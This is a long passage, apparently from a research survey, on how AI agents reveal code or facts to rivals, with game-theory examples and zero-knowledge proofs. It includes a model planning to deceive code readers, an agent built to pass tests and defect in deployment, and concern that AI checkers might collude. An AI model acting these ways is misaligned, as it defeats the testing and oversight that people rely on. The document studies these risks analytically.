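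The finished program contained the copied functions and a vaguely named scoring function, but no comment and no decoy. The separate instructions for writing code had forbidden comments, which explains the missing comment but not the missing decoy. The simulation was easy to see, in a short loop near the end. The episode shows that a model can plan to deceive a reader, but it doesn't show that such a plan would work.

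A reader can prevent some kinds of deception by deleting comments and class names before reading the code. These don't affect what a program does, and all four models in the table did as well without them, so the reader loses almost nothing. Scrambling the remaining names would remove more false clues, but a weak reader needs honest names more than a strong one does, so scrambling might hurt it more than it helps.

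Unused functions and hidden conditions remain after this cleaning. A reader can run the program to see which parts it uses, but tests may miss a condition that applies only in rare situations. A proof covers those situations too. DUPOC cooperates only when it has a proof, so misleading code can't make it cooperate with a defector. It also doesn't cooperate with honest code that is too complicated to analyse, which gives a cooperative owner a reason to write clearly.

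CUPOD gives a rival the opposite incentive. It defects only if it can prove that the other side will defect, so a rival can collect 3 by writing a program that defects in a way too complicated for CUPOD to prove. An agent that reads code poorly is therefore safer if it refuses to cooperate when the code confuses it, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games such as Chicken, refusing can also lead to a bad outcome.

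### Making the exchange more equal

The most useful remedy is for the stronger side to act through a simple program that the weaker side can check. The firm would keep its main model private and let a 200-line program negotiate with the supplier, which would also reduce the firm's exposure. This works best where good play is simple. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment became shorter and simpler over the rounds, as players settled on variants of copying the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, the programs mostly became more complex, so one simple enough to check would probably play worse.

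The firm must also be unable to override the simple program. The supplier has to check whether the code follows the program's terms and whether those terms suit the supplier. For example, the program may clearly offer a discount on orders above 500 units, but the firm may have chosen 500 because its main model predicts that the supplier will never order that much.

The stronger side can also supply a proof about the delegate. Finding a proof may be very hard, but under Critch and colleagues' assumptions, the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. They point out that if two copies of DUPOC tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first, both would finish in a fraction of a second.

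Duclaux and colleagues show that this division of labour works on a larger scale. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of their 159,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A reader has to trust only Lean's checker, an existing library of logic and ten definitions, not the agents. But the work took about two months and dealt with programs of a few lines, and the outcomes of some pairings still depend on an open problem in logic. The supplier could use such a proof for a short delegate, but not for the firm's neural network.

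Giving both sides an equally strong reader would remove part of the imbalance. In the example with ten flaws each, both would find eight, and each would end up with 20. The Coin Game and Prisoner's Dilemma results fit this, since deceptive players gained little against opponents that used the same model. However, no experiment there pitted a strong reader against a weak one. Equal readers don't help if one program has many more flaws than the other, which is likely if the weaker side also writes worse code. Strong readers could also make matters worse by finding more flaws on both sides, unless they report those flaws only to the program's owner or work for a shared inspector that keeps them private.

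Staged disclosure limits how much the weaker side can lose before it stops sharing. If that side reveals its program in four parts, with the flaws spread evenly, the first part exposes it to a loss of 10 instead of 40. The stronger side should go first at each stage, because it learns more from each part it receives. But a patient rival can keep quiet about the flaws it finds until it has seen everything, so good behaviour in the early stages is weak evidence that it can be trusted. Some flaws appear only when the parts work together, so the weaker side may be most exposed at the last stage.

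The two sides could instead agree on a handicap, such as a time limit or a weaker model for the stronger reader. They can enforce this only if the stronger side reads the code in a supervised session, since nobody can check how long a rival studies a copy it keeps. The handicap should limit the search for flaws but leave enough capacity to verify cooperation, because cooperation can fail for both sides if either one's proof limit falls below Critch's threshold. Equal limits don't rule out exploitation, since a DUPOC can exploit a CUPOD with the same limit.

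A payment is easier to enforce than a limit on reading. In the example, the stronger side gains 50 and the weaker side loses 10, so any payment between 10 and 50 leaves both better off than no exchange. Agreeing on the amount is difficult because the stronger side knows better how many flaws it is likely to find and has a reason to understate the number.

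## Choosing which facts to reveal

An owner can also make an exchange safer by revealing less. A rival rarely needs the whole program to decide how to act, and often needs only one fact, such as whether the agent will pay.

### The least that changes a rival's decision

Suppose a supplier can ship goods before a purchasing agent pays. It earns 20 if the agent pays and loses 80 if it doesn't. If the supplier thinks the agent will pay with probability p, shipping is worth

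20p − 80(1 − p),

which is above 0 only when p is above 0.8. A supplier that starts at 0.6 refuses. A disclosure that raises its estimate to 0.81 gets the goods shipped, and one that raises it to 0.99 achieves nothing more, unless the supplier also cuts its price as the risk falls. The owner should therefore list the disclosures that would take the supplier past 0.8, and choose the one with the least exposure.

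A fact is better evidence that an agent will pay if fewer non-payers can show it. Suppose 60% of agents pay, all of them can show a certain fact, and a share x of the non-payers can show it too. An agent that shows the fact then pays with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4x), which is above 0.8 if x is below 0.375. If every non-payer can show it, the probability stays at 0.6, no matter how much the disclosure reveals about the agent.

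In practice, owners can change the program x. They know which fact the supplier will look for, and some will write a program for which that fact is true but that still doesn't pay.

### When evidence leaves the game unchanged

Duclaux and colleagues model disclosure by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A fixed rule, which they call a transparency map, determines what belief each submitted program gives the other side. If the rule always assigns the true program a probability of 1, the players are reading each other's code. If it produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits, they learn nothing. Most real cases fall between these two, such as when a rival can query a model or knows only which model family it belongs to.

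A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its agent does without changing what the other side sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there is another program that takes that action on that belief and produces the same belief in the other side as the original.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.) If two programs are in equilibrium, either owner could swap in a program that looks the same to the rival and makes a best reply to the rival's action. The rival's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would act as before, and the owner would gain unless its original program was already making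 a best reply. Each action must therefore be a best reply to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium is the outcome of a pure program equilibrium, because each owner can submit a program that ignores its input and plays its part.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if even one player can switch to defecting without the other detecting it, both players defect in every pure equilibrium. The player who can't be detected defects, and the other does too, because it gets at least 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. An owner therefore gains nothing by opening its own code if the other side's evidence would look the same whether or not that side meant to cooperate.

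### Two agents with the same test results

Suppose a seller tests two purchasing agents, Steady and Turncoat, on three orders before a real deal for 5,000 units. Steady always cooperates. Turncoat cooperates on orders of up to 1,000 units and defects on larger ones.

| Order | Steady | Turncoat |
|---|---|---|
| **100 units (test)** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **500 units (test)** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
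| **900 units (test)** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **5,000 units (real deal)** | Cooperates | Defects |

With the earlier payoffs, if the seller cooperates with every agent that passes, Steady earns its owner 2 and Turncoat earns its owner 3. An owner who knows the tests therefore submits Turncoat. A seller who expects this will defect against agents that pass, so both sides get 1, as they would without any tests. Adding more tests on small orders would not change this result.

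Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter such behaviour only if the agent can't distinguish the real situation from a test. Suppose the seller runs one test on an order of 5,000 units, and the agent can't tell it from the deal. Consider a program that defects with probability p each time. It passes with probability 1 − p and then earns 2 + p on average. If it fails, the seller defects and the program earns at most 1. Its average is therefore at most

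(1 − p)(2 + p) + p = 2 − p²,

so the owner does best with p = 0. A single test is enough here, because the program can't save its defection for the real deal. But the agent must have no other clue, such as the date or a record of earlier deals. A program that counts its deals could cooperate in the first and defect in the second.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much programs need to know about each other before they cooperate. They took eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DUPOC, CUPOD and one that always defects. They gave each a probability distribution over which program it was facing, spread across programs that resembled its true opponent in behavior or code structure.

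Transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this signal removes. Each program also has a caution level. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew who that opponent was. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

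| Caution | Signal from behaviour | Signal from code structure |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. The single threshold depends on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but so do some ranges of low transparency when caution levels are high.

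A revealer should therefore find out how cautious its rival is before deciding what to show. A faint signal is enough for a rival with a caution of 0.5, while a rival that demands certainty forces full disclosure. Signals about code structure need to reveal less than signals about behaviour when the rival is trusting, but more when it is cautious.

DUPOC also loses its protection when it acts on a belief about which program it faces. Suppose a seller running DUPOC knows only that a buyer's agent comes from a certain vendor. Nine in ten of that vendor's agents provably cooperate with DUPOC, and the rest always defect. With a caution of 0.8, DUPOC cooperates because it finds proofs for 90% of the possibilities. A buyer with one of the defecting agents then gets 3, and the seller gets 0. Each proof is correct, but it is about a program the buyer may not be running. The seller still averages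 1.8, which is better than the 1 it would get by refusing everyone, but that advantage lasts only until more buyers notice that the defecting agent gets a higher payoff.

These experiments measure the benefits of transparency but not the risks of exposure. None of the programs has a price limit to hide or a weakness outside the game. The closest case is a variant with two added programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DUPOC. In that variant, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation at full transparency, down from 100% without the added programs. The researchers are worried about too much cooperation, because they have in mind AI systems that are supposed to check each other and might collude.

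### Showing only how similar two agents are

An owner can go further and reveal only a single number to the rival. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al.) studies agents that learn, perhaps from a mediator, only how much their two policies differ.

In the paper's simplest example, each owner submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so that owner's agent defects 20% of the time and the other defects 10% of the time. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives the defector 1. The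 owner who switched now averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, compared with 3 before, because making its agent defect more often also makes it less similar to the other agent, which then defects more often too.

The paper proves that showing the rival a single bit, 0 or 1, can support every cooperative outcome that showing it the full code can. But the bit can be 0 only when the other side has submitted the agreed program, so whoever computes it needs to know a great deal about both policies.

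The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to use such a number in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Without preparation, the networks generally learned to defect. When each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and responding well to random policies, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation.

Language models respond to similarity without any special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that their similarity to the other player was somewhere between 0% and 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. Many models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. On that reasoning, with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating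 at 80% is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 1. This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100%.

In the same experiments, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest revealer could therefore win some models' trust with a meaningless number.

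The choice of test also matters, because a revealer that can choose the test can largely choose the score. When Kundu and colleagues calculated scores from how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the models nearly always defected against each other. When the scores came from moral dilemmas, the models got about 72% of the best possible joint payoff.

A single score reveals little, but a rival can still learn from a high one that its own agent is a good stand-in to practise against. If the rival can change its agent and request a new score each time, it can also use the accumulated information to work towards a copy.

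### Rating the facts an owner could show

These ratings are judgements based on the results so far, not measurements.

| Fact | What it assures | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour in a defined set of situations** | A lot about those situations, if the agent can't recognise a test; little about others | Little, if the situations avoid private data |
| **Training record** | Little, because one method can produce different policies | A lot, because the rival can train a similar agent |
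| **Resource limits** | Whether the agent can check what its partner sends | Little if the owner gives a minimum; more if it gives the exact figure |
| **Decision module without private data** | A lot, if the module has the final say | A moderate amount, because the rival can search the module for flaws |

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* conjectures that agents could cooperate if they could tell that similar learning procedures had produced their policies. But the method Piche and colleagues used sometimes produced greedy models instead of cooperative ones, so a partner shown only a record of the method couldn't have known which kind it was facing. The owner also has to prove that the record belongs to the model in use.

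Revealing an agent's resource limits helps partners if the agent is a DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that the other agent will cooperate. If its owner announces that it can handle proofs of up to a million characters, a partner knows how simple its own code has to be. If the agent is a CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other agent will defect, a rival can use the same figure to work out how complicated a program must be to defect unpunished. An owner can prove that the agent can handle at least a certain size of problem by having it solve one, but can't prove an upper limit this way, because the agent could be holding back. A bank can confirm a spending cap, but the cap may be the price limit the owner wants to hide.

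If the owner can separate the decision module from the rest of the agent, revealing only that module is often the best choice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that earlier schemes for conditional commitment may be impractical because they require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code. Revealing only a small module reduces that burden. For example, a purchasing agent could show its payment code and keep its price limit, supplier list and forecasts in a separate, private file.

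The owner must check that the promise holds whatever the private file contains. Compare two rules:

- "Pay within three days of delivery."
- "Pay within three days of delivery if the budget file allows it."

A supplier that reads the first rule knows it will be paid, provided the module controls the money. Under the second rule, the owner can refuse to pay by changing the budget file, and the supplier can't detect this because the visible code stays the same. Some promises can't be separated from private data. For example, a seller learns little from the rule "accept any price below our limit" unless it also learns something about the limit. In such cases, the owner may be able to prove a narrower claim cryptographically without showing the file.

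Private facts are much harder to separate from decision-making when a single neural network handles both. The owner then has to act through a small program, as the large firm could with its supplier. That program can guarantee payment, but not that the network will negotiate in good faith.

### Hidden tests

Owners can run tests in private and show only the good results. Merck, for example, delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to one public test and may then run more in secret. The sender can hide the extra results but can't fake them, and the other side doesn't know how many extra tests the sender could run.

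Their example has three possible responses, which could represent a rival offering an agent no credit, limited credit or full credit. These are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the agent's owner. The rival gives limited credit if the probability that the agent is reliable is at least one-third, and full credit if it is at least two-thirds. Suppose 20 of every 100 agents are reliable, and there are two public tests. All reliable agents pass both tests. Half of the unreliable ones pass the lenient test, and one in eight pass the strict test.

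| Public test | Reliable agents that pass | Unreliable agents that pass | Credit after a pass | Owner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | 20 | 40 | Limited | 1.2 |
| **Strict** | 20 | 10 | Full | 0.9 |

The lenient test is better for owners if no one can run hidden tests. Now suppose half of the owners can privately run one more test that shows for certain whether their agent is reliable. After a lenient pass, the owners of ten reliable agents can show a good result and get full credit. The owners of the other 50 agents that passed have no good result to show, and only ten of those agents are reliable. Because each has only a 20% chance of being reliable, the rival gives none of them credit, including the ten reliable agents whose owners hid nothing. The owners' average falls to 0.3.

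The strict test still averages 0.9, because a pass already earns the best terms and no owner gains from a further test. Owners can do better by designing the public and private tests together, but a formula from Dai and colleagues gives a best possible average of 1.05 in this example, still below 1.2.

The loss disappears if the rival knows exactly how many extra tests the owner could run. The owner can then prove it has hidden nothing by running that many tests, even pointless ones, and showing every result. The rival can't easily know this number for an AI agent, because the owner can test the agent thousands of times on its own computers. Dai and colleagues show that if the rival can't rule out any number of hidden tests, one possible equilibrium is for the owner to reveal everything about the question at issue. In the credit example, only the 20 reliable agents would then get credit,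 for an average of 0.6.

An owner can avoid much of the pressure to reveal more by agreeing to a test strict enough that a pass earns the best terms on offer. Alternatively, the rival could commit its own program to ignore all results except those of the agreed test. The owner would then gain nothing by volunteering other results, and the rival would have no reason to treat silence as a bad sign.

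## Making disclosure conditional on the other side's disclosure

Some facts are too dangerous to show to every rival but safe to show to one that has bound itself not to misuse them. Country 2, the strong country in the earlier example, could have let inspectors in if country 1 had first committed to making a fair offer and not attacking country 2's weak point. Country 1 may want a promise in return, and then each side's promise depends on the other's.

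Promises like these can become circular. An early version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) illustrates the problem with Pennsylvania's tax rules, which exempt people who work there but live in another state if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. If state B exempts state A's residents whatever A does, A has no reason to exempt B's. Each state should therefore exempt only the residents of states that would exempt its own, but then A's decision depends on B's, which depends on A's.

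### Devices that decide what to disclose

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid the circle with devices, which are rules that act for the players. They call a player's private information its type, such as "strong army, weak point in the north". Their game has three steps:

1. Each player learns its type and submits a device, at the same time as the others.
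2. Each device takes the other devices as input and decides, for each other player, whether to disclose its owner's type. It can withhold the type but can't fake it.
3. Each device chooses an action, using whatever types the others have disclosed.

The players agree on a set of devices and a joint plan of action. If everyone submits the agreed devices, all of them disclose their types and carry out the plan. If one player submits anything else, the others disclose their types only to one another and punish that player. This avoids circularity because each device checks which devices the others submitted, not what those devices will do.

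Two conditions determine what the players can achieve. A payoff is *feasible* if some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's types, produces it. It is *interim individually rational* if each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much from the agreement as it could get while the others punish it. In symbols, the others must have a punishment τ such that, for every type t<sub>j</sub> of player j,

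x<sub>j</sub>(t<sub>j</sub>) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> E[u<sub>j</sub>(t, a, τ(t<sub>−j</sub>)) | t<sub>j</sub>].

Here x<sub>j</sub> is player j's expected payoff from the agreement, u<sub>j</sub> is its payoff from action a, t lists everyone's types, t<sub>−j</sub> lists the other players' types, and E is the average over the types player j doesn't know. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet both conditions. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

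These payoffs include every efficient one that gives each player at least its minimum. A payoff is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3 for one player and 0 for the other is also efficient, but no device can support it, because the player who gets 0 could defect and get at least 1.

The formula also shows why punishers must keep their types secret from the player they punish. That player has to choose one action that does best on average over the others' possible types. If it knew their types, it could choose the best response to them and would usually expect a higher payoff, so the punishment would deter it less.

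### The country with a weak point

Suppose country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2's army is strong, and the other numbers are as before. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that country 2 disclose its type only if country 1 commits both to offer it a share equal to its chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. If country 1 commits to anything else, country 2 discloses nothing and fights.

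| | Country 1 expects | Country 2 gets if strong | Country 2 gets if weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Conditional disclosure, shares equal to the chance of winning** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Conditional disclosure, shares of 0.55 and 0.11** | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| **Country 1 refuses to commit, and they fight** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Country 1 accepts the proposed deal because 0.70 is better than 0.60, although it would do even better if there were no devices and it could make its usual low offer. With shares of 0.55 and 0.11, everyone does better than they would without disclosure. Both agreements are possible under the theorem, but it doesn't determine which one the countries will choose.

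*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) studies devices that can't disclose types. With these devices, a payoff must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain from being treated as a different type. Giving a strong country 2 a share of 0.6 and a weak one 0.2 fails this test, because the weak one would claim to be strong. To avoid war for certain, country 1 would have to offer both types at least 0.5. That would leave it at most 0.5, less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, so these devices can't always prevent a war.

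Celik and Peters point out in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Forges avoids an infinite regress by restricting which contracts players may use. Peters and Szentes allow any contract that a formal language can express, including one that refers to other contracts. But the contract a player offers can depend on its type, so anyone who reads it may learn that type, and a player who plans to break the agreement can use that information. In the version Peters and Szentes published in 2012, such contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could arrange. If country 2 disclosed to everyone in this way, country 1 could refuse the deal, attack the weak point and expect 0.65 instead of 0.60, so agreements worth less than 0.65 to it would fail.

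Being able to choose which facts to disclose would be enough for country 2, but DiGiovanni and Clifton give another example where it isn't enough. A village's warriors camp on a mountain, and those who camp higher are stronger. An invader wants to drop paratroopers close to the camp, while the village wants them to land far from its houses at the foot of the mountain. Warriors who camp low therefore stay silent so that the paratroopers land higher up. On a scale from 0 to 1, villages with a strength below about 0.38 stay silent, and all end up fighting. Of these, when the village's strength is above about 0.18, both sides would have preferred a settlement that depended on the true strength.

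### Programs that simulate each other

The agreed devices recognise only one another, so they punish a device that would behave the same way but has different text. Oesterheld's 2019 program for the Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this weakness. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that the program works even against a large neural network that nobody can prove anything about, because it only has to run the network.

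Two copies simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates without simulating, which each program does with probability ε. At ε = 0.01 the chain contains 100 programs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both copies cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.02 at ε = 0.01, compared with 2 for cooperating.

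DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this program to agents with private information. All programs at the same level of simulation read the same random number between 0 and 1. For an agent with one rival, the main steps are:

```
To decide whether to disclose:
    if this level's number is below ε, disclose
    simulate the rival's disclosure and its action
    if the rival discloses and plays its agreed part, disclose
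    otherwise, don't disclose

To choose an action:
    simulate the rival's disclosure
    if the rival doesn't disclose, punish it
    if this level's number is below ε, play the agreed part
    simulate the rival's action
    if the rival plays its agreed part, play the agreed part
    otherwise, punish it
```

The full program also cuts short simulations that might never end, and lets players who are punishing someone share information with one another.

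The small chance of unconditional cooperation also gives a dishonest rival a chance to profit. A rival that breaks the agreement can escape punishment only if one of the first two random numbers is below ε, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>2</sup>. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that it gains at most

δ = u((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1),

where u is the highest payoff any player can get. If u is 1, δ is about 0.02 at ε = 0.01 and about 0.23 at ε = 0.1.

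The rival gains less than this, or nothing, if it does clearly better under the agreement than under punishment. Country 1 expects 0.70 from the proposed agreement and 0.60 from war, and can never get more than 1.05, the whole territory plus a successful attack. Even at ε = 0.1, breaking the agreement would give it at most 0.19 × 1.05 + 0.81 × 0.60 = 0.69, less than the 0.70 it expects from the agreement.

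A smaller ε reduces this risk but makes the simulations longer. The proof that they end relies on two numbers in a row falling below ε, which takes about 110 levels on average at ε = 0.1 and about 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

The formula also applies to only one interaction. The program discloses its secret whenever the first number is below ε, even to a rival that offers nothing in return. At ε = 0.01, a rival that can try 100 times has a 63% chance of learning the secret, so the owner needs to limit the number of attempts.

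### Why a program must not know that it is in a simulation

A program that recognised a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton let each program see the random numbers for its own level and the next one, but not how deep in the chain of simulations it is. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game that could end after any round, where players can't save their defection for the last round because they don't know which round that is.

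Real agents have other clues, such as whether their payments reach the bank, so whoever runs the simulation has to imitate these convincingly.

With three or more players, simulation also takes much more computation. If each program simulates two others with probability 0.99, each simulation starts an average of 1.98 more, so the tenth level has more than 900. Simulating only one randomly chosen player isn't a solution, because if player A sees B defect in a simulation, A can't tell whether B is cheating or punishing C for cheating.

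Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having all the programs read a shared random sequence, so that every branch of the simulation stops in time. They prove that these programs can reach any feasible payoff that gives each player more than its guaranteed minimum. Without shared randomness, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-matching approach can. The players therefore need a random source that none of them controls.

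### Sharing the program can reveal the secret

Country 1 needs a copy of country 2's program to simulate it, and that copy may contain country 2's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that country 1 could then read the type without disclosing anything itself, which would defeat the purpose of the program. They suggest keeping private data in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents read each other's code inside a sealed box.

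The theorem also assumes that players can prove their types, bind themselves to their devices and show that the code they shared is the code that runs. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment abilities this requires. They think neural networks could learn to make the decisions that their program makes by fixed rules, but how to do this is an open question. Two networks trained separately by different developers may be unable to recognise each other's commitments, so the developers may have to coordinate in advance.

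### Who goes first

The model assumes that everyone submits a device at the same moment, but in practice one side may gain by committing earlier. Suppose country 1 binds itself to offer 0.11 before country 2 has submitted anything. A weak country 2 accepts, because it would get only 0.10 by fighting, while a strong one fights. Country 1 expects 0.74, more than the 0.70 it would get from the proposed agreement, so it has a reason to commit early. But if country 2 has already bound itself to fight anyone who makes such an offer, the result is war.

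*Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, an online post, proposes a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and its choice can depend on what the others have decided. According to the post, this would start new races over the timing of those decisions, so it proposes further rules to manage them.

Both sides should commit to a deal before any secret is disclosed. *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016) studies the opposite order, in which players first exchange unverified messages and can still reject a contract afterwards. With verified secrets, that order is dangerous for the revealer, because a rival could learn the weak point and then reject the deal. Country 2 can avoid this by first publishing its rule for when it will disclose and what it will accept. The rule can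 be the same for every type, so it needn't reveal anything about its army. Country 1 then commits to its side of the deal, and country 2 discloses its type only after that.

### Disclosing in small steps

Two owners who can't make binding commitments could instead take turns disclosing small parts. Suppose each has ten parts to disclose, and each part exposes its owner to a loss of 1 and is worth 3 to the other side. Each owner gains 20 from a complete exchange. If one stops responding, the other has sent only one part without getting one in return.

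However, whoever sends the last part gets nothing in return and would save 1 by keeping it. The other owner expects this and keeps its own last part too. The same reasoning applies to the ninth part, and so on back to the first, so in theory the exchange never starts. A final deal worth more than 1 to each side would prevent this if it depended on complete disclosure. Uncertainty about which round is the last would also prevent it. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, an owner who stops early saves 1 but gives up an average of nine more rounds, worth 2 each.

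A revealer that can commit in advance can also use later disclosures as a reward. In a two-stage example from *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024), the informed player discloses everything in the first stage, and discloses again in the second only if the other player acted as the informed player wanted. Both sides' interests are aligned by the second stage, so without a commitment, a threat to withhold information wouldn't be credible.

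Repeated dealings are only a partial substitute for binding commitments. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares the two for a class of games that includes contributing to a shared project. Players who can make binding commitments in a single game can achieve any payoff that endless repetition can support, but the reverse isn't true. The equilibria of the repeated game also give the same payoffs as equilibria in which the players reveal all their private information, so repetition offers little to an owner who needs to keep some information secret.

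Disclosure steps of equal size can also carry very different risks. Suppose country 2's weak point is in one of 1,024 places, and each step halves the number of places left. If country 1 gains 0.05 from a successful attack and loses 0.08 from a wrong guess, it attacks only when it is more than about 62% sure of the place. After nine steps two places remain, so country 1 is only 50% sure and still doesn't attack. The tenth step reveals the exact place and exposes country 2 to the whole loss, so country 2 should hold back that step unless country 1 has already bound itself not to attack.

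## Proving a property without showing the model

Disclosing a secret in small steps still ends with the rival knowing it. In the example of the two countries, country 2 would have done better to prove that its army was strong and show nothing else. Because an agent's policy consists of code and numbers, its owner can sometimes do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a rival that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing anything else. The owner still has to choose a statement that is safe for the rival to know, because a seller who learns that an agent will accept a price of 105 has no reason to ask for less.

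### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A proof about a hidden model takes four steps:

1. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. This is a sealed value that reveals nothing about the weights (it is *hiding*) and that the owner can't later open to different weights (it is *binding*).
2. The owner states a claim about the committed weights in mathematical form.
3. The owner uses the weights to compute a proof of the claim.
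4. The rival checks the proof against the commitment and the claim, without seeing the weights.

Suppose a model has only two weights, 7 and 3, and its owner claims that they add up to 10. The owner has used a type of commitment that lets anyone add sealed numbers together, or multiply them by a known number, without opening them. The exchange then goes like this:

- The owner picks two random numbers, 52 and 19, to use as masks. It commits to them and announces that they add up to 71.
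- The rival picks a random number, 4, as a challenge.
- The owner multiplies each weight by 4, adds the mask, and sends the results, 28 + 52 = 80 and 12 + 19 = 31.
- The rival checks that 80 and 31 match the sealed numbers, and that they add up to 71 + 4 × 10 = 111.

This proof is *complete*, meaning that an honest owner with a true claim always passes, and *sound*, meaning that an owner with a false claim almost never does. If the weights were 7 and 5, the owner could announce that the masks add up to 79, but it would pass only if the challenge turned out to be 4, and it has to announce the sum before it sees the challenge. Real systems draw the challenge from so many numbers, often about 2<sup>256</sup>, that guessing it is practically impossible.

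Finally, the proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning the rival learns only that the claim is true. The rival can't work back from 80 and 31 to the weights because it doesn't know the masks. Weights of 6 and 4 with masks of 56 and 15 would have produced the same numbers. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes every masked number equally likely. They also usually compute the challenge by scrambling the owner's earlier messages, so the owner can publish the proof as a file for anyone to check.

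### Proving that small changes don't alter a decision

A useful claim about a neural network involves millions of weights and infinitely many possible inputs. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, built a system called PANDA for one such claim, *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input x<sub>0</sub> if it gives the same answer for every input close to x<sub>0</sub>. In symbols, if the network's answer at x<sub>0</sub> is c, then for every other answer t,

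f<sub>t</sub>(x) ≤ f<sub>c</sub>(x) for all x within ε of x<sub>0</sub>,

where f<sub>c</sub> and f<sub>t</sub> are the scores that the network gives to the two answers. For example, a hospital might want to prove that a typo in a patient's symptoms won't change the patient's risk rating, but publishing the weights could reveal data about the patients it trained the model on.

The method is easiest to follow on a tiny purchasing agent. Suppose the agent accepts a price x whenever

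f(x) = 6 − max(0, x − 100)

is above 0. Its owner wants to prove that it accepts every price from 95 to 105, but to hide the numbers 6 and 100, because they show that it would accept any price below 106. It can't test every price in the range, since there are infinitely many.

PANDA builds on an existing method called CROWN, which replaces each bend in the network with straight lines. Let z = x − 100, so z runs from −5 to 5. Over that range, max(0, z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 2.5, which meets it at both ends. Therefore

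f(x) ≥ 6 − (0.5z + 2.5) = 3.5 − 0.5z,

which is smallest at z = 5, where it equals 1. Since 1 is above 0, the agent accepts every price in the range. In a larger network, CROWN works through the layers in order and uses the bounds for earlier layers to calculate those for later ones.

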